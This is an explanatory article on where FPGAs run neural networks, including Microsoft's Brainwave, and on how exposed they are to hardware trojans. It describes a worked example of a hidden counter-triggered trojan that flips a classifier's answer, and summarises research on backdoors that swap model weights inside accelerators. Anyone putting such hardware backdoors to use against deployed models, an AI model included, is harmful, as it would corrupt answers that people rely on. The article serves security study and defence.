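# Where FPGAs run neural networks in production, and how exposed they are to hardware trojans

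## FPGAs, bitstreams and hardware trojans

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can reconfigure its circuits after manufacture by loading a configuration file called a bitstream. FPGAs have long been used in communications equipment, cars, medical devices and military systems. Interest in running neural networks on them grew after 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet beat older methods at recognising images but needed far more arithmetic.

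Most neural networks run on hardware other than FPGAs, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs). GPUs are programmable chips with thousands of small arithmetic cores. ASICs, such as Google's TPU, are custom chips whose circuits are fixed once they are made. FPGAs do a smaller share of the work, nearly all of it inference, which means running a trained network to get an answer.

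An FPGA's circuit is loaded from a file, so anyone who can alter the file can alter the circuit. A hardware trojan is malicious circuitry hidden in a design. Several research groups have built trojans into FPGA accelerators, hardware that does a neural network's arithmetic faster than a general processor can. The risk outside the laboratory depends on which working systems contain FPGAs and who can access their designs.

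### What an FPGA contains

The basic element of an FPGA is the lookup table. A table with n inputs stores 2ⁿ bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can implement any logic function of those inputs, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. A two-input table that stores 0001 is an AND gate, and overwriting those bits with 0111 turns the same table into an OR gate. Each table has a flip-flop beside it. Flip-flops are one-bit memories that can take a new value at each clock tick, which lets a circuit count or store data.

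Commercial FPGAs mostly use six-input lookup tables in blocks of eight to ten, according to *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning* (Boutros, Arora and Betz, 2024). A grid of wires and programmable switches connects the blocks. The switches fill more than half the area of a logic block and its surrounding wiring, and they cause much of an FPGA's inefficiency.

Multiplying with lookup tables takes a lot of space, so manufacturers place ready-made arithmetic units (DSP blocks) across the chip, along with small memories (block RAM). A large FPGA has more than 10,000 of these memories, and the circuit can read all of them at once within a clock cycle or two. At 20 kilobits each, Intel's size, 10,000 blocks hold about 25 megabytes, enough for some 25 million weights (the numbers a network learns in training) at 8 bits each. A bigger network has to spread over several FPGAs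 or fetch its weights from memory outside the chip. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that speed then depends heavily on the bandwidth of the outside memory.

Newer devices add blocks designed for neural networks. AMD's Versal chips have an array of AI Engines, small vector processors fixed in silicon next to the programmable logic. Intel's Stratix 10 NX replaces the usual arithmetic units with "tensor blocks" that compute sums of products. *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (Taka, 2026) reports up to 77 trillion 8-bit operations per second on a Versal chip and 68 trillion on the Stratix for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates most networks.

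### From code to bitstream

A designer describes the circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog or VHDL, or writes C-like code that a high-level synthesis (HLS) tool translates. *Unraveling the Integration of Deep Machine Learning in FPGA CAD Flow* (2023) covers the next steps. Synthesis turns the description into a netlist, a list of gates, registers and the connections between them. The tools then pack the gates and registers into groups that fit the chip's logic blocks, place each group at a physical position and route the wires between them. The last step writes these choices out as the bitstream. According to *ARIANNA* (2025), each bit controls a specific element of the chip, such as a wiring switch or a lookup table entry.

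Compilation takes hours, but loading the finished bitstream takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The bitstream holds settings for tables and switches, with none of the names or structure of the original code, so working out what it does requires slow reverse engineering.

### Against GPUs and custom chips

*Architectural Design and Performance Analysis of FPGA based AI Accelerators* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) places FPGAs between GPUs, which are more flexible, and custom chips, which are more efficient. The table follows that comparison, with compile times from Boutros and colleagues.

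| | GPU | FPGA | Custom chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | High | Lower than the other two | Highest |
| Delay for one input | Depends on batching | Low and predictable | Predictable |
| Power | High | Often low, varies with the design | Lowest for its own task |
| Cost of starting | Low, mature software | Moderate, needs hardware skills | Very high |
| Changing the circuit | Impossible, but software is flexible | Hours to compile, weeks to put a new operation into service | A new chip, which takes years |

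Being rewirable makes FPGAs much larger and slower than custom chips. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, built the same three accelerator designs on an Intel FPGA and as custom chips, and ran three image-recognition networks on each. The FPGA versions took up 8.7 times the area on average, and the custom chips were 2.8 to 6.3 times faster.

Whether an FPGA outperforms a GPU depends on batching. A GPU keeps its cores busy by processing many inputs together, which raises its throughput, the number of inputs it finishes per second, but makes each one wait longer. On Nvidia's V100, going from one image at a time to eight tripled the throughput and made the delay 2.2 times as long. HPIPE, a tool that generates a separate FPGA circuit for each network, ran the image classifier ResNet-50 at four times the V100's throughput when the GPU took images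 singly, and returned each answer in under a millisecond. When the GPU worked in batches of eight, the FPGA's lead fell to 1.4 times, though it still answered sooner. Boutros and colleagues report these figures in their 2024 survey. Both chips are several generations old, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the reason for it still holds. FPGAs suit tasks that need fast single answers, while GPUs suit training, where nobody is waiting for any one answer.

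The evidence is mixed on whether FPGAs use as little power as writers often say, and much depends on how well the task fits the chip. *FPGA-Enabled Machine Learning Applications in Earth Observation* (2025) cites one comparison in which a desktop GPU did three times as many operations per watt as a small FPGA, and another in which an FPGA beat Nvidia's low-power Jetson Nano by a factor of 2.7. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026) collects power ratios at equal performance. For recurrent networks, which read their input in sequence, the FPGA drew between 1.02 and 4.16 times the GPU's power. For pattern recognition at a Large Hadron Collider experiment, it drew about half the GPU's power.

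In many of the remaining cases, the choice depends on cost. A custom chip has a high one-off design cost but a low cost per unit. If N is the design cost, f the price of an FPGA unit and c the price of a custom one, the custom chip pays for itself after N/(f − c) units. *Binary Neural Network Implementation for Handwritten Digit Recognition on FPGA* (2025) gives $150 for a small FPGA board and $5 to $10 for a mass-produced custom chip. Suppose the design costs $14 million and the chip $10. Each unit then saves $140, and the break-even point is 100,000 units. If the network changes so much that the chip needs a redesign, the company pays N again and has to break even again. The custom chip is therefore usually the better choice when volumes are large and the workload is stable.

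Sudarshan and colleagues found the same pattern for carbon emissions as for cost. They assumed that an FPGA needs four times the area and three times the power of a custom chip to run a neural network equally fast, and that one FPGA can serve successive applications while each new application needs a new custom chip. With a million devices and two years per application, the FPGA had lower total emissions from the third application onward. With around nine million devices, it took more than six applications for the FPGA to have lower emissions. Custom chips would therefore emit less for an operator running one steady kind of network on a huge fleet, while FPGAs would emit less for a physics experiment with a few hundred boards and a changing algorithm.

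### Two ways to run a network

A small neural network layer might multiply a weight matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, 3) by the input vector (4, 2). The first output is 2×4 − 1×2 = 6 and the second is 1×4 + 3×2 = 10.

One way to compute this is to build a processor, called a soft processor or overlay, out of the FPGA's own logic. The simplest version has a single unit that multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It fetches the weight 2 and computes 8, then fetches −1 and brings the total down to 6. Two more steps give 4 and then 10. For the next layer, the same unit fetches the next set of weights. Real soft processors, such as Microsoft's Brainwave, have thousands of multipliers and do many of these steps at once, but they still compute the layers one at a time, following a list of instructions.

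A dataflow design gives every layer its own circuits. Here the layer gets four multipliers, one for each weight, and two adders. The multipliers compute all four products in one clock cycle, and the adders output 6 and 10 in the next. The results go straight to the next layer's circuits while this layer starts on a new input. If the designer builds the weights into the circuit, some of the multipliers are unnecessary, because multiplying by 1 takes only a wire, multiplying by 2 only shifts the bits one place, and a weight of zero needs no circuit.

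The dataflow design wastes less, but the chip has to hold every layer at once, and changing the network means spending hours compiling a new bitstream. Boutros and colleagues consider that delay prohibitive for services that update their models daily. With a soft processor, a new network requires only a new list of instructions, which a compiler produces in seconds.

### Trigger and payload

A hardware trojan has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it does once active. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) uses these standard definitions. Some trojans are always active, but stealthy ones are triggered by a rare input or a long sequence of events, which ordinary testing is unlikely to produce.

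Suppose the two outputs above are a traffic-sign reader's scores, 6 for "speed limit" and 10 for "stop". The higher score wins, so the answer is "stop". Now add a counter made of twenty flip-flops that goes up by one with every image. When all twenty bits are 1, an extra gate forces the bit worth 8 in the "speed limit" score to 1. That score changes from 6 (0110 in binary) to 14 (1110), so the answer becomes "speed limit".

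The counter first reaches that state at image number 1,048,575. An engineer who switches the device on and tests it with 10,000 images will find nothing wrong. In service, at 1,000 images a second, the trojan fires after about 17.5 minutes. It corrupts one answer and the count starts again, though one more flip-flop could keep the payload active until someone restarts the chip. Restarting also resets the counter to zero, so the fault disappears if an engineer restarts the chip to investigate it.

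*Security of Neural Networks from Hardware Perspective* (Xu, Arafin and Qu, 2021) describes other trojans, which are triggered by a hidden extra pin, certain pixels in the input, a value partway through the calculation, or a particular order of labels. Payloads can sit anywhere along the network and may blank the input, disable some of the multipliers, disturb the numbers passing between layers, or swap the final label.

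None of this changes the model file. The owner can verify the file's cryptographic checksum and still get wrong answers, because the change happens inside the accelerator. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) points out that defences that inspect the model miss the trojan for the same reason. The maker of a soft processor usually does not know which network it will run, so a trojan planted at that stage has no particular weights to target. The paper's trojan therefore lies dormant until someone loads its targets later. An attacker who alters a dataflow design has an easier task, because the circuit already contains the network's structure.

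### Where a trojan can get in

A trojan can enter as early as the design code, which a dishonest engineer or contractor can alter. Few teams write all of that code themselves, and the IP cores (ready-made circuit blocks) they buy or download can contain trojans. Design tools can also introduce them. A compromised compiler could add circuitry that appears nowhere in the source code, and it could also bypass the tests meant to catch such changes, as *Trojan-Resilient NTT* (2026) warns in its account of threats to FPGAs. Many FPGAs load the compiled bitstream from a separate memory chip, and someone who can write to that memory can replace the circuit unless encryption and signing of the bitstream stop them. The factory could also tamper with the FPGA's silicon.

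In December 2022, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published four reports on protecting the FPGAs in defence systems during manufacture, acquisition, programming and first attachment. One of them explains how to review third-party IP for trojans, according to HSToday's *NSA Releases Series on Protecting DoD Microelectronics from Adversary Influence*.

Custom chips and GPUs are exposed to trojans in most of the same ways, since their makers also use bought-in cores and design tools. But malicious circuitry must be in a fixed chip before it leaves the factory, even if its instructions come later, as in the design of Warnecke and colleagues. An FPGA can be given malicious circuitry for as long as someone can send it a bitstream. On Amazon's cloud, for instance, a customer can register a finished design as an image and load it onto any number of rented FPGAs, as often as they like, according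 to AWS's *Amazon EC2 F2 Instances* page. A trojan in that design would reach every one of those chips years after their manufacture.

Manufacturing is the only stage at which an FPGA is less exposed to trojans than a custom accelerator. A foundry making a custom accelerator has the entire circuit design. A foundry making blank FPGAs does not know what circuit a customer will load or which part of the chip it will occupy, so planting a trojan against a particular network is much harder.

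## Three views on whether FPGA trojans matter for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general models and the computing clusters that train and serve them. These clusters run mostly on GPUs and custom chips, but Warnecke and colleagues, like several other groups, built their trojan on an FPGA. One view is that such research concerns other kinds of system. A second is that it still bears on frontier AI, and a third is that hardware trojans are too impractical to matter on any chip.

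### A problem for specialised and edge systems

Frontier models are a poor fit for FPGAs. The companies that run these models can process many users' requests in batches, and they buy enough hardware to justify designing a custom chip. The models are also far too big for an FPGA's own memory. At 25 million weights per chip, a model with 500 billion weights would need 20,000 large FPGAs to avoid fetching weights from outside memory. Large cloud providers that once ran neural networks on FPGAs have since moved that work to GPUs and custom chips.

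The published attacks also suggest a threat to specialised systems. Warnecke and colleagues use a self-driving car's traffic-sign reader as their example and consider the threat especially apparent in military and aerospace equipment. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off) in which the attacker changes a few of the model's weights and adds a small circuit to the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* presents HAMLOCK as a threat to phones, cars and other edge devices. The researchers tested the attack on image classifiers, where the payload only has to push one label above the others. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so forcing a single output might achieve little, and an attacker would probably need a different payload.

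GPUs also lack the FPGA's particular weakness, a circuit that someone can replace after the sale. Warnecke and colleagues used this weakness in their experiment to load the altered weights through a bitstream update. In a fixed chip, the attacker would have to build in a hidden interface to receive those weights.

The trojans could still kill people, for example by making a car misread a stop sign. But on this view, the research should worry carmakers and defence contractors more than the companies that build frontier models.

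### A problem for frontier AI

FPGA trojans could matter for frontier AI in three separate ways, and any one of them would be enough.

Warnecke and colleagues argue that an FPGA can stand in for other accelerators. They chose one because academic researchers can get access to FPGAs, and they call their experiment "a good approximation" of a trojan in a custom chip. An accelerator usually cannot hold a whole model, so it fetches the weights from memory a portion at a time, and their added circuit replaces a few of them as they arrive. They point out that Google's TPU is similar in architecture to the Vitis AI DPU, the ready-made AMD accelerator they attacked. They also name the TPU and Apple's Neural Engine as chips designed without a particular model in mind. Only the TPU matters for frontier models, because Apple's chip is used in phones and laptops. The researchers did not build a trojan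 into either chip, so their statement that the attack "carries easily over" to custom chips rests on the similarity of the designs.

Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of *HAMLOCK*, told Help Net Security that the paper's method of watching a network's internal values should also work for language models on FPGAs and custom chips. His group is still working on this. According to *HAMLOCK*, the added circuit only has to compare a few bits, so the technical barrier is low for anyone who already controls a chip's design or manufacture. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) applies the concern to GPUs and TPUs. It lists corrupted models, backdoors and stolen information as possible results of a trojan, but cites only one source for this.

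The startup Positron has sold servers that run language models on FPGAs. For models run like these, assessing the risk from FPGA trojans doesn't require extrapolating from one chip to another. The uncertainty is how many models run this way and whether any of them count as frontier models.

GPU servers also contain companion FPGAs, which start, power, monitor or guard the server and run no neural network. A trojan in one of them could not swap weights as Warnecke and colleagues did, but it might shut the server down or let altered firmware run. Experiments on neural network accelerators are poor evidence for this kind of attack, and work on other FPGA circuits is more relevant. Paar (2022), who also co-authored the traffic-sign experiment, described an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans*. An attacker with brief physical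 access to a device finds the cipher's substitution tables in the bitstream and replaces them with weak ones. If the device encrypts stored files, it can still read its own data, and the data still look encrypted, but the attacker can recover them without the key.

### An unlikely threat anywhere

In the same talk, Paar said that there were no true hardware trojans in the wild and that all the examples came from academia, even though research on them had grown. By his count, Google Scholar listed 17 publications from 2007 that mentioned hardware trojans or malicious hardware, and more than 1,100 from 2021. Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues also knew of no reported cases when they wrote *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (2023), a study for the German government's cybersecurity innovation agency.

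A simple explanation is that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a model to give wrong answers can publish a poisoned model for others to download, log in with stolen credentials or alter a server's firmware. *HAMLOCK* describes backdoors planted through a model's weights as "exceptionally easy". In the attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the attacker has to get the trojan into the accelerator's design or manufacture, and later get into the finished product to copy the model and load the altered weights. Anyone with that much access to the product could often change the model or its software directly. The trojan hides the attack from checks on the model file, but that justifies the extra work only if the victim runs those checks.

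Hardware specialists publicly debated the cost of hardware attacks after October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek alleged that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro. Apple and Amazon, which Bloomberg named as victims, denied it. In Securing Hardware's *hardware implants*, hardware security specialist Joe FitzPatrick pointed out that an attacker could do most of what Bloomberg described by altering the firmware of the management controller, a small extra computer on the board. That would be just as stealthy and far cheaper. Hardware attacks also scale badly, because putting malicious hardware on 10,000 machines starts with recruiting people and leaves physical evidence, while putting malicious software on them is a system management problem. FitzPatrick objected that "there are so many easier ways to do this" even though, as AppleInsider reported, he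 had a financial interest in people worrying about hardware.

Schneier made the same objection in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018) and added that a photograph of the chip would have appeared by then. Markettos judged the story technically plausible in *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, though a reader asked why the attackers had not simply installed malicious firmware. After Bloomberg published a longer account in February 2021, Schneier wrote in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, "I seem to have been wrong." Others, including the security researcher Nicholas Weaver, still disbelieved the reporting. Schneier changed his mind about whether the attack had happened, but cheaper methods existed either way. If it did happen, the attackers chose a more expensive method even though cheaper ones were available.

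FitzPatrick's argument came from a dispute about extra chips on motherboards, and it works less well for FPGAs. A trojan in a bitstream is a file, so it needs no factory and leaves no extra component. The argument is strongest against trojans in GPUs and TPUs, because someone would have to insert them before the chips were finished. It is therefore a particular problem for anyone who treats the FPGA experiments as a warning about frontier hardware.

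Criticism also comes from inside the field. In *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, Krieg (2023) examines the collection of sample trojans that researchers commonly use to test detection methods, and questions whether defences will work if they depend on assumptions that nobody can verify in realistic settings. Krieg notes that attacks on software supply chains have become a reality, but does not dismiss the hardware threat and concludes that hardware needs better verification.

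### Replies to the sceptics

The lack of known cases may partly reflect secrecy. John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that no cases had been openly documented, but that hardware companies are much more tight-lipped than software companies. RAND, a US research institute, interviewed security experts for a 2024 report on protecting AI models from theft. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on detected attacks would therefore be too low.

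A good implant may also be hard to recognise. According to Boing Boing's *Bunnie Huang's tour-de-force explanation* (2019), hardware engineer Bunnie Huang doubted Bloomberg's story partly because the alleged implants looked like implants, when a spy could have made them look like ordinary components. If Huang is right, an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence that a board has no implant. Still, trojans that were kept secret or well disguised would look the same from outside as no trojans at all, so these replies weaken the sceptics' evidence without providing any for the other side.

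RAND's report distinguishes the full cost of an attack from the cost of one more attack. A state that has already paid for the staff, tools and access can use them again for much less. Designing a trojan may also be getting cheaper. *CITADEL* (2026) describes building trojans by hand as labour-intensive and hard to scale, and uses language models to generate them as test cases for detection tools. This automation saves design work, but the attacker still has to get the circuit into someone else's chip.

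Researchers have also gone beyond artificial examples. *Interdiction in Practice* (2019) describes a trojan against a high-security USB drive, motivated by reports that the NSA intercepted equipment during shipment to install backdoors. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) acknowledges the doubts about Bloomberg's claims but argues that demonstrations of such attacks justify research. Sisejkovic and colleagues make a similar argument, on the grounds that an attacker can insert a trojan even with basic tools. This is a fair case for studying defences, but it does not establish that a company with a limited security budget should protect against trojans before it protects against stolen passwords.

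I think the most persuasive reply is that the cheap methods may become expensive, which the cost argument doesn't rule out.

Matthew Hicks co-wrote a 2016 paper on a trojan that needs as little as one gate. He told Semiconductor Engineering that chipmakers once "laughed" at the idea and asked why anyone would do that. Hicks argues that attackers move down a layer as defenders secure the one above, and that they are most likely to target the design stage next, because inserting a trojan there is much like altering software.

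RAND's plans for protecting AI models follow a similar order. The 2024 report sets out five levels of security, and only the highest restricts hardware suppliers to in-house teams or extremely reliable sources. RAND considered that level unattainable at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes special facilities that would meet it with existing technology, but with limited connectivity and fixed software. Stolen passwords and altered model files would be much less useful to an attacker there, so tampering with the hardware would become comparatively attractive. The sceptics' ranking of the threats still applies to an ordinary company with weak passwords.

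### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on four questions of fact:

- Where do FPGAs run neural networks in service? If they do so almost entirely in cars, scientific instruments and similar systems, the research mainly concerns those fields. If companies also serve leading language models on them, part of frontier AI is directly exposed.
- Who can change the configuration of each FPGA? Trojans are a remote worry where one careful manufacturer writes the design and the chip accepts only signed bitstreams. They are a more practical one where contractors, suppliers or a poorly protected update system can supply a new circuit.
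- Do the results carry over to other chips? Similar architecture suggests that a weight-swapping circuit could work in a TPU, but an attacker would still have to get it through the design and manufacture of a chip that nobody can rewire afterwards.
- What could the FPGAs inside GPU servers do? One that only switches the power on and off could cause an outage. One that checks firmware before the server starts could let an attacker take control of the machine, without the attacker having to know anything about the neural network running on it.

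## Microsoft's Catapult and Brainwave

Microsoft built the largest known system for running neural networks on FPGAs. Project Catapult, which began in 2011, put the chips into the company's servers. Project Brainwave later used some of these chips to run neural networks for the Bing search engine, Office 365 and Azure cloud customers. Most of the FPGAs did other work, though, and it is unclear what remains of Brainwave today.

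### From the Bing pilot to every new server

Catapult's first large trial used 1,632 servers to rank Bing's search results. The ranking program computed features of each document, such as how often a search word occurred in it, and a machine-learned model turned them into a score. That model used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, not a neural network. A Microsoft slide deck, *Accelerating Microsoft's AI Ambitions*, dates the pilot to 2013 and says the FPGAs ran the trees 40 times faster. Ranking as a whole gained much less. Putnam et al. (2016), in *A Reconfigurable Fabric for Accelerating Large-Scale Datacenter Services*, report that the FPGAs raised each server's ranking throughput by 95% under heavy load. At a fixed load, they cut the delay of the slowest requests by 29%.

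The pilot linked its FPGAs in groups of 48 through a separate network. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture*, by Caulfield, Chung and colleagues, explains why Microsoft abandoned that layout in 2016. The cabling was expensive, a failed FPGA disrupted its neighbours, and no more than 48 chips could work together directly.

In the new design, each FPGA sits between its server's network card and the switch at the top of the rack. All the server's traffic passes through the FPGA, which can encrypt it. The FPGA can also exchange messages with any other FPGA in the data centre without involving either server's processor. A round trip takes about 3 microseconds within a rack and averages 19 microseconds across the largest part of the network, which can connect 250,000 machines.

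Microsoft wanted the same hardware in nearly every new server, because a uniform fleet is easier to manage. The board therefore had to be useful for search, networking and future workloads. It also had to fit in a small slot and draw no more than 35 watts, which ruled out most GPUs of the time.

Before the worldwide rollout, Caulfield and colleagues installed 5,760 of these servers in a working data centre and copied live Bing traffic to them for a month. Two FPGAs failed permanently. Stray errors flipped an average of one configuration bit per 1,025 machine-days, or five to six a day across all the servers. Circuitry on each chip checked the configuration about every 30 seconds and corrected such errors. Each board's flash memory held one application bitstream and a known-good bitstream that loaded at power-on.

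With an FPGA, a ranking server could handle 2.25 times as many queries while keeping the slowest 1% within the same time limit. But these FPGAs computed only some of the features, and the machine-learned model ran in software. A separate, small neural network test sent artificial traffic to a pool of FPGAs that several programs shared over the network. Reaching an FPGA remotely added 1% to the average delay and 32% to the 99th-percentile delay. One FPGA could serve two or more very busy clients, so a service could often use fewer FPGAs than servers.

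### How many ran neural networks

According to the slide deck, Microsoft had deployed FPGAs in more than a million servers by 2017. This figure includes servers whose FPGAs handled Azure's network traffic or Bing's ranking features. Bing first ran a neural network on FPGAs in 2017, according to the same timeline, so very few of the million servers can have been running one for long.

*A Configurable Cloud-Scale DNN Processor for Real-Time AI* (Fowers, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2018) gives a better figure for neural networks, reporting that Brainwave was running on "tens of thousands of nodes". If that means 20,000 to 90,000 FPGAs, it is 2% to 9% of a million. The comparison is rough because the figures are a year apart and the paper does not define a node or report how busy each one was.

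A trojan in Brainwave's circuit could have changed a neural network's answers on a very large number of servers. A trojan in the networking circuit could have reached many more servers, but it would have had no neural network to corrupt.

### How Brainwave ran a network

Burger (2017) presented Brainwave in *Microsoft unveils Project Brainwave for real-time AI* as a system for answering each request as soon as it arrived. *Serving DNNs in Real Time at Datacenter Scale with Project Brainwave*, by Chung, Fowers and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how it did so.

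Most of the preparation happened before any request arrived. Software converted a trained model from a tool such as TensorFlow into a graph of operations. It split the graph into pieces small enough for the memory of a single FPGA, and assigned any operations the FPGAs could not handle to ordinary processors. A compiler turned each piece into instructions for Brainwave's soft processor.

The system next took as many FPGAs as the model needed from the shared pool, loaded the weights into their on-chip memory and gave the service a network address. Any server in the data centre could send requests to that address, and the FPGAs responded directly, without involving the servers that housed them. Some recurrent networks process a sentence both forwards and backwards, and Microsoft could run each direction on a separate FPGA.

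Inside the FPGA, a small control processor issued the instructions. The largest unit multiplied a matrix of weights by a vector, as in the earlier two-by-two example. On Intel's Stratix 10, Fowers and colleagues divided that unit into 6 engines, each with 400 rows of 40 multipliers, or 96,000 multipliers in total. Every multiplier had its own connection to a nearby memory that held its weights. The results then passed through units for addition, multiplication and the network's other functions without going through outside memory.

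Each multiplier does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. At 250 million cycles a second, 96,000 multipliers perform 48 trillion operations a second, or 48 teraflops. One instruction could start more than 7 million of these operations, and the program for a recurrent layer took fewer than 100 lines.

Warnecke and colleagues built a trojan to replace weights as an accelerator fetched them from outside memory. Brainwave usually loaded its weights once and kept them on the chip, so a similar trojan would have had to act during loading, or else target the multipliers or the on-chip memory. Microsoft wrote most of the soft processor itself, but the control processor was an off-the-shelf core called Nios.

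### Why a single request keeps a GPU waiting

A GPU can multiply much faster than it can fetch weights from memory. Fowers and colleagues report that one step of an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, takes 64 million operations if the network has 2,000 units. Half of those operations are multiplications, so the step uses 32 million weights, which occupy 128 megabytes at 32 bits each.

If the GPU's memory delivers 500 gigabytes a second, a reasonable assumption for a high-end card of 2017, reading the weights takes 256 microseconds. Nvidia's Titan Xp, the GPU that Fowers and colleagues used for comparison, has a peak speed of 12.1 teraflops and could finish the arithmetic in 5.3 microseconds, so its arithmetic units would be busy about 2% of the time. The measured figure on a slightly larger LSTM was 2.7%. The GPU has to read the weights again for the next step, because that step depends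 on the result of this one and the weights are too large to stay on the chip.

Batching helps because the GPU can use each weight for several requests after reading it once. With 32 requests, the arithmetic takes 170 microseconds and the reading still takes 256, so the arithmetic units could be busy up to two-thirds of the time. But each user waits longer.

Brainwave avoided the wait by keeping the weights next to the multipliers. According to Chung and colleagues, a Stratix 10 has 11,721 small memories that can each supply 40 bits per clock cycle. At 600 MHz, they can supply a total of 35 terabytes a second, 70 times the GPU figure assumed above. Brainwave ran at lower clock speeds but still finished the 2,000-unit step in 718 cycles, or about 3 microseconds. An ideal machine with the same number of multipliers would have needed 352 cycles.

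The advantage is much smaller for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, so a GPU can do many operations with each weight it reads from memory, even when it processes a single image. One layer of ResNet-50 needs 231 million operations but only 247 kilobytes of data.

### A number format with a shared exponent

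The 30 megabytes of memory on a Stratix 10 would fill up quickly at 8 bits per weight. Microsoft saved space with a format in which a group of numbers shares one exponent.

Ordinary floating-point formats store a sign, a mantissa (the digits) and an exponent (the scale) for every number. *Pushing the Limits of Narrow Precision Inferencing at Cloud Scale* (Rouhani, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of formats called Microsoft Floating Point, or MSFP. In MSFP12, one of these formats, each number has its own sign and 3-bit mantissa, but 16 numbers share an 8-bit exponent, so each number takes an average of 1 + 3 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits.

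For example, the largest of the four weights 6, −2.5, 1 and 0.4 sets the scale for all of them. A 3-bit mantissa can hold whole numbers from 0 to 7, so 6 fits with a scale of 1. The hardware drops the fractional parts, so the weights become 6, −2, 1 and 0.

Let the inputs be 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. With a shared scale of 1/8, the hardware stores them exactly, as 6, 4, 2 and 4. It can now compute the sum of products with small whole numbers:

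6×6 − 2×4 + 1×2 + 0×4 = 30

Multiplying by the two scales, 1 and 1/8, gives 3.75. The exact answer is 3.70. They are this close partly because the two rounding errors offset each other.

One very large weight can make the other weights in its group inaccurate. If the first weight were 60, the scale would have to be 8, and the other three weights would all become zero. Other groups are unaffected, so smaller groups are more accurate but need more exponents.

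Multiplying small whole numbers takes far less circuitry than ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and an FPGA can have multipliers of exactly the width a model needs. In Brainwave's 2018 version, each number had its own sign and 2-bit mantissa, but 128 or more numbers could share a 5-bit exponent, so each weight took little more than 3 bits. At that size, a recurrent layer with 47 million weights takes about 18 megabytes, instead of 47 at 8 bits per weight, and fits on the Stratix 10.

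The loss of accuracy depends on the network, and MSFP12 suited the text models that Bing used better than it suited small image networks. Rouhani and colleagues found that, with MSFP12 and some retraining, ResNet-50 kept 96.7% of its original accuracy, while MobileNet, a compact image network, kept only 86.3%. One of Microsoft's own models, for search relevance, kept 99.2%, and another, for reading comprehension, lost no accuracy. With 7-bit mantissas, every network in the comparison kept at least 99.8%.

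### Measured results

The best-known result is 39.5 teraflops on a Stratix 10 handling one request at a time, which is 82% of the chip's 48-teraflop peak in this configuration. Chung and colleagues got it from an early chip at 300 MHz, running a large GRU (another kind of recurrent network) for 480 steps. The whole request took under a millisecond, including the host computer's share of the work. The GRU was a benchmark and differed from Bing's own models.

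| Network | Brainwave | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark GRU, 480 steps, early Stratix 10 (Chung and colleagues) | Under 1 ms, 39.5 teraflops | None given |
| Benchmark GRU, 750 steps, early Stratix 10 (Fowers and colleagues) | 2.0 ms, 35.9 teraflops | Titan Xp GPU: 178.6 ms, 0.4 teraflops |
| Image network based on ResNet-50, Arria 10 (Fowers and colleagues) | 1.8 ms, 559 images a second | Nvidia P40 GPU: 2.17 ms, 461 images a second |
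| Bing's TP1 (Chung and colleagues) | 0.85 ms | Ordinary processor: 9 ms, with a smaller model |
| Bing's DeepScan (Chung and colleagues) | 5 ms | Ordinary processor: 15 ms, with a smaller model |

All the figures are for single requests. The Bing rows give the time within which the system answered 95% of requests.

The comparison with the Titan Xp favors the FPGA because the GPU used 32-bit numbers, while the FPGA used a narrower format. The GPU's peak speed was a quarter of the FPGA's. But the FPGA also reached 75% of its peak speed and the GPU only 3% of its own, mostly because the GPU had to wait for memory.

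The P40 comparison is fairer because that GPU used 8-bit numbers. Brainwave was slightly ahead, even though its Arria 10 was made with an older manufacturing process than the GPU. When the P40 processed 16 images together, it reached 2,270 images a second, about four times the FPGA's rate, but each batch took 7 milliseconds. Brainwave was far ahead on single requests to recurrent networks but well behind on large batches of images.

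The efficiency figures are estimates rather than direct measurements. Chung and colleagues projected 720 billion operations per watt for finished chips at peak speed. Fowers and colleagues estimated 287 billion by dividing the measured 35.9 teraflops by the chip's maximum power of 125 watts.

### Bing, Office and Azure

Bing used TP1 and DeepScan to find passages that could answer a question. To answer in time on ordinary processors, Microsoft had to shrink both models to about a tenth of their size and remove DeepScan's recurrent layers. The speed-ups in the table are only part of the benefit, because Brainwave also ran the larger, more accurate versions. Brainwave also ran a production image network based on ResNet-50, whose output could feed into Bing's ranking.

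Bing's models changed often, and engineers adapted the soft processor to them. Chung and colleagues say that modified bitstreams went into production every few days to every few weeks. Being able to update the hardware this often was a strength of the FPGA, but it also meant that an attacker who had compromised the build process would soon have had a chance to insert a trojan.

By 2020, Brainwave had spread beyond search. Microsoft wrote that year, in *A Microsoft custom data type for efficient inference*, that the system was "used heavily in Bing and for our Office 365 workloads" and that dozens of models in the two products used MSFP.

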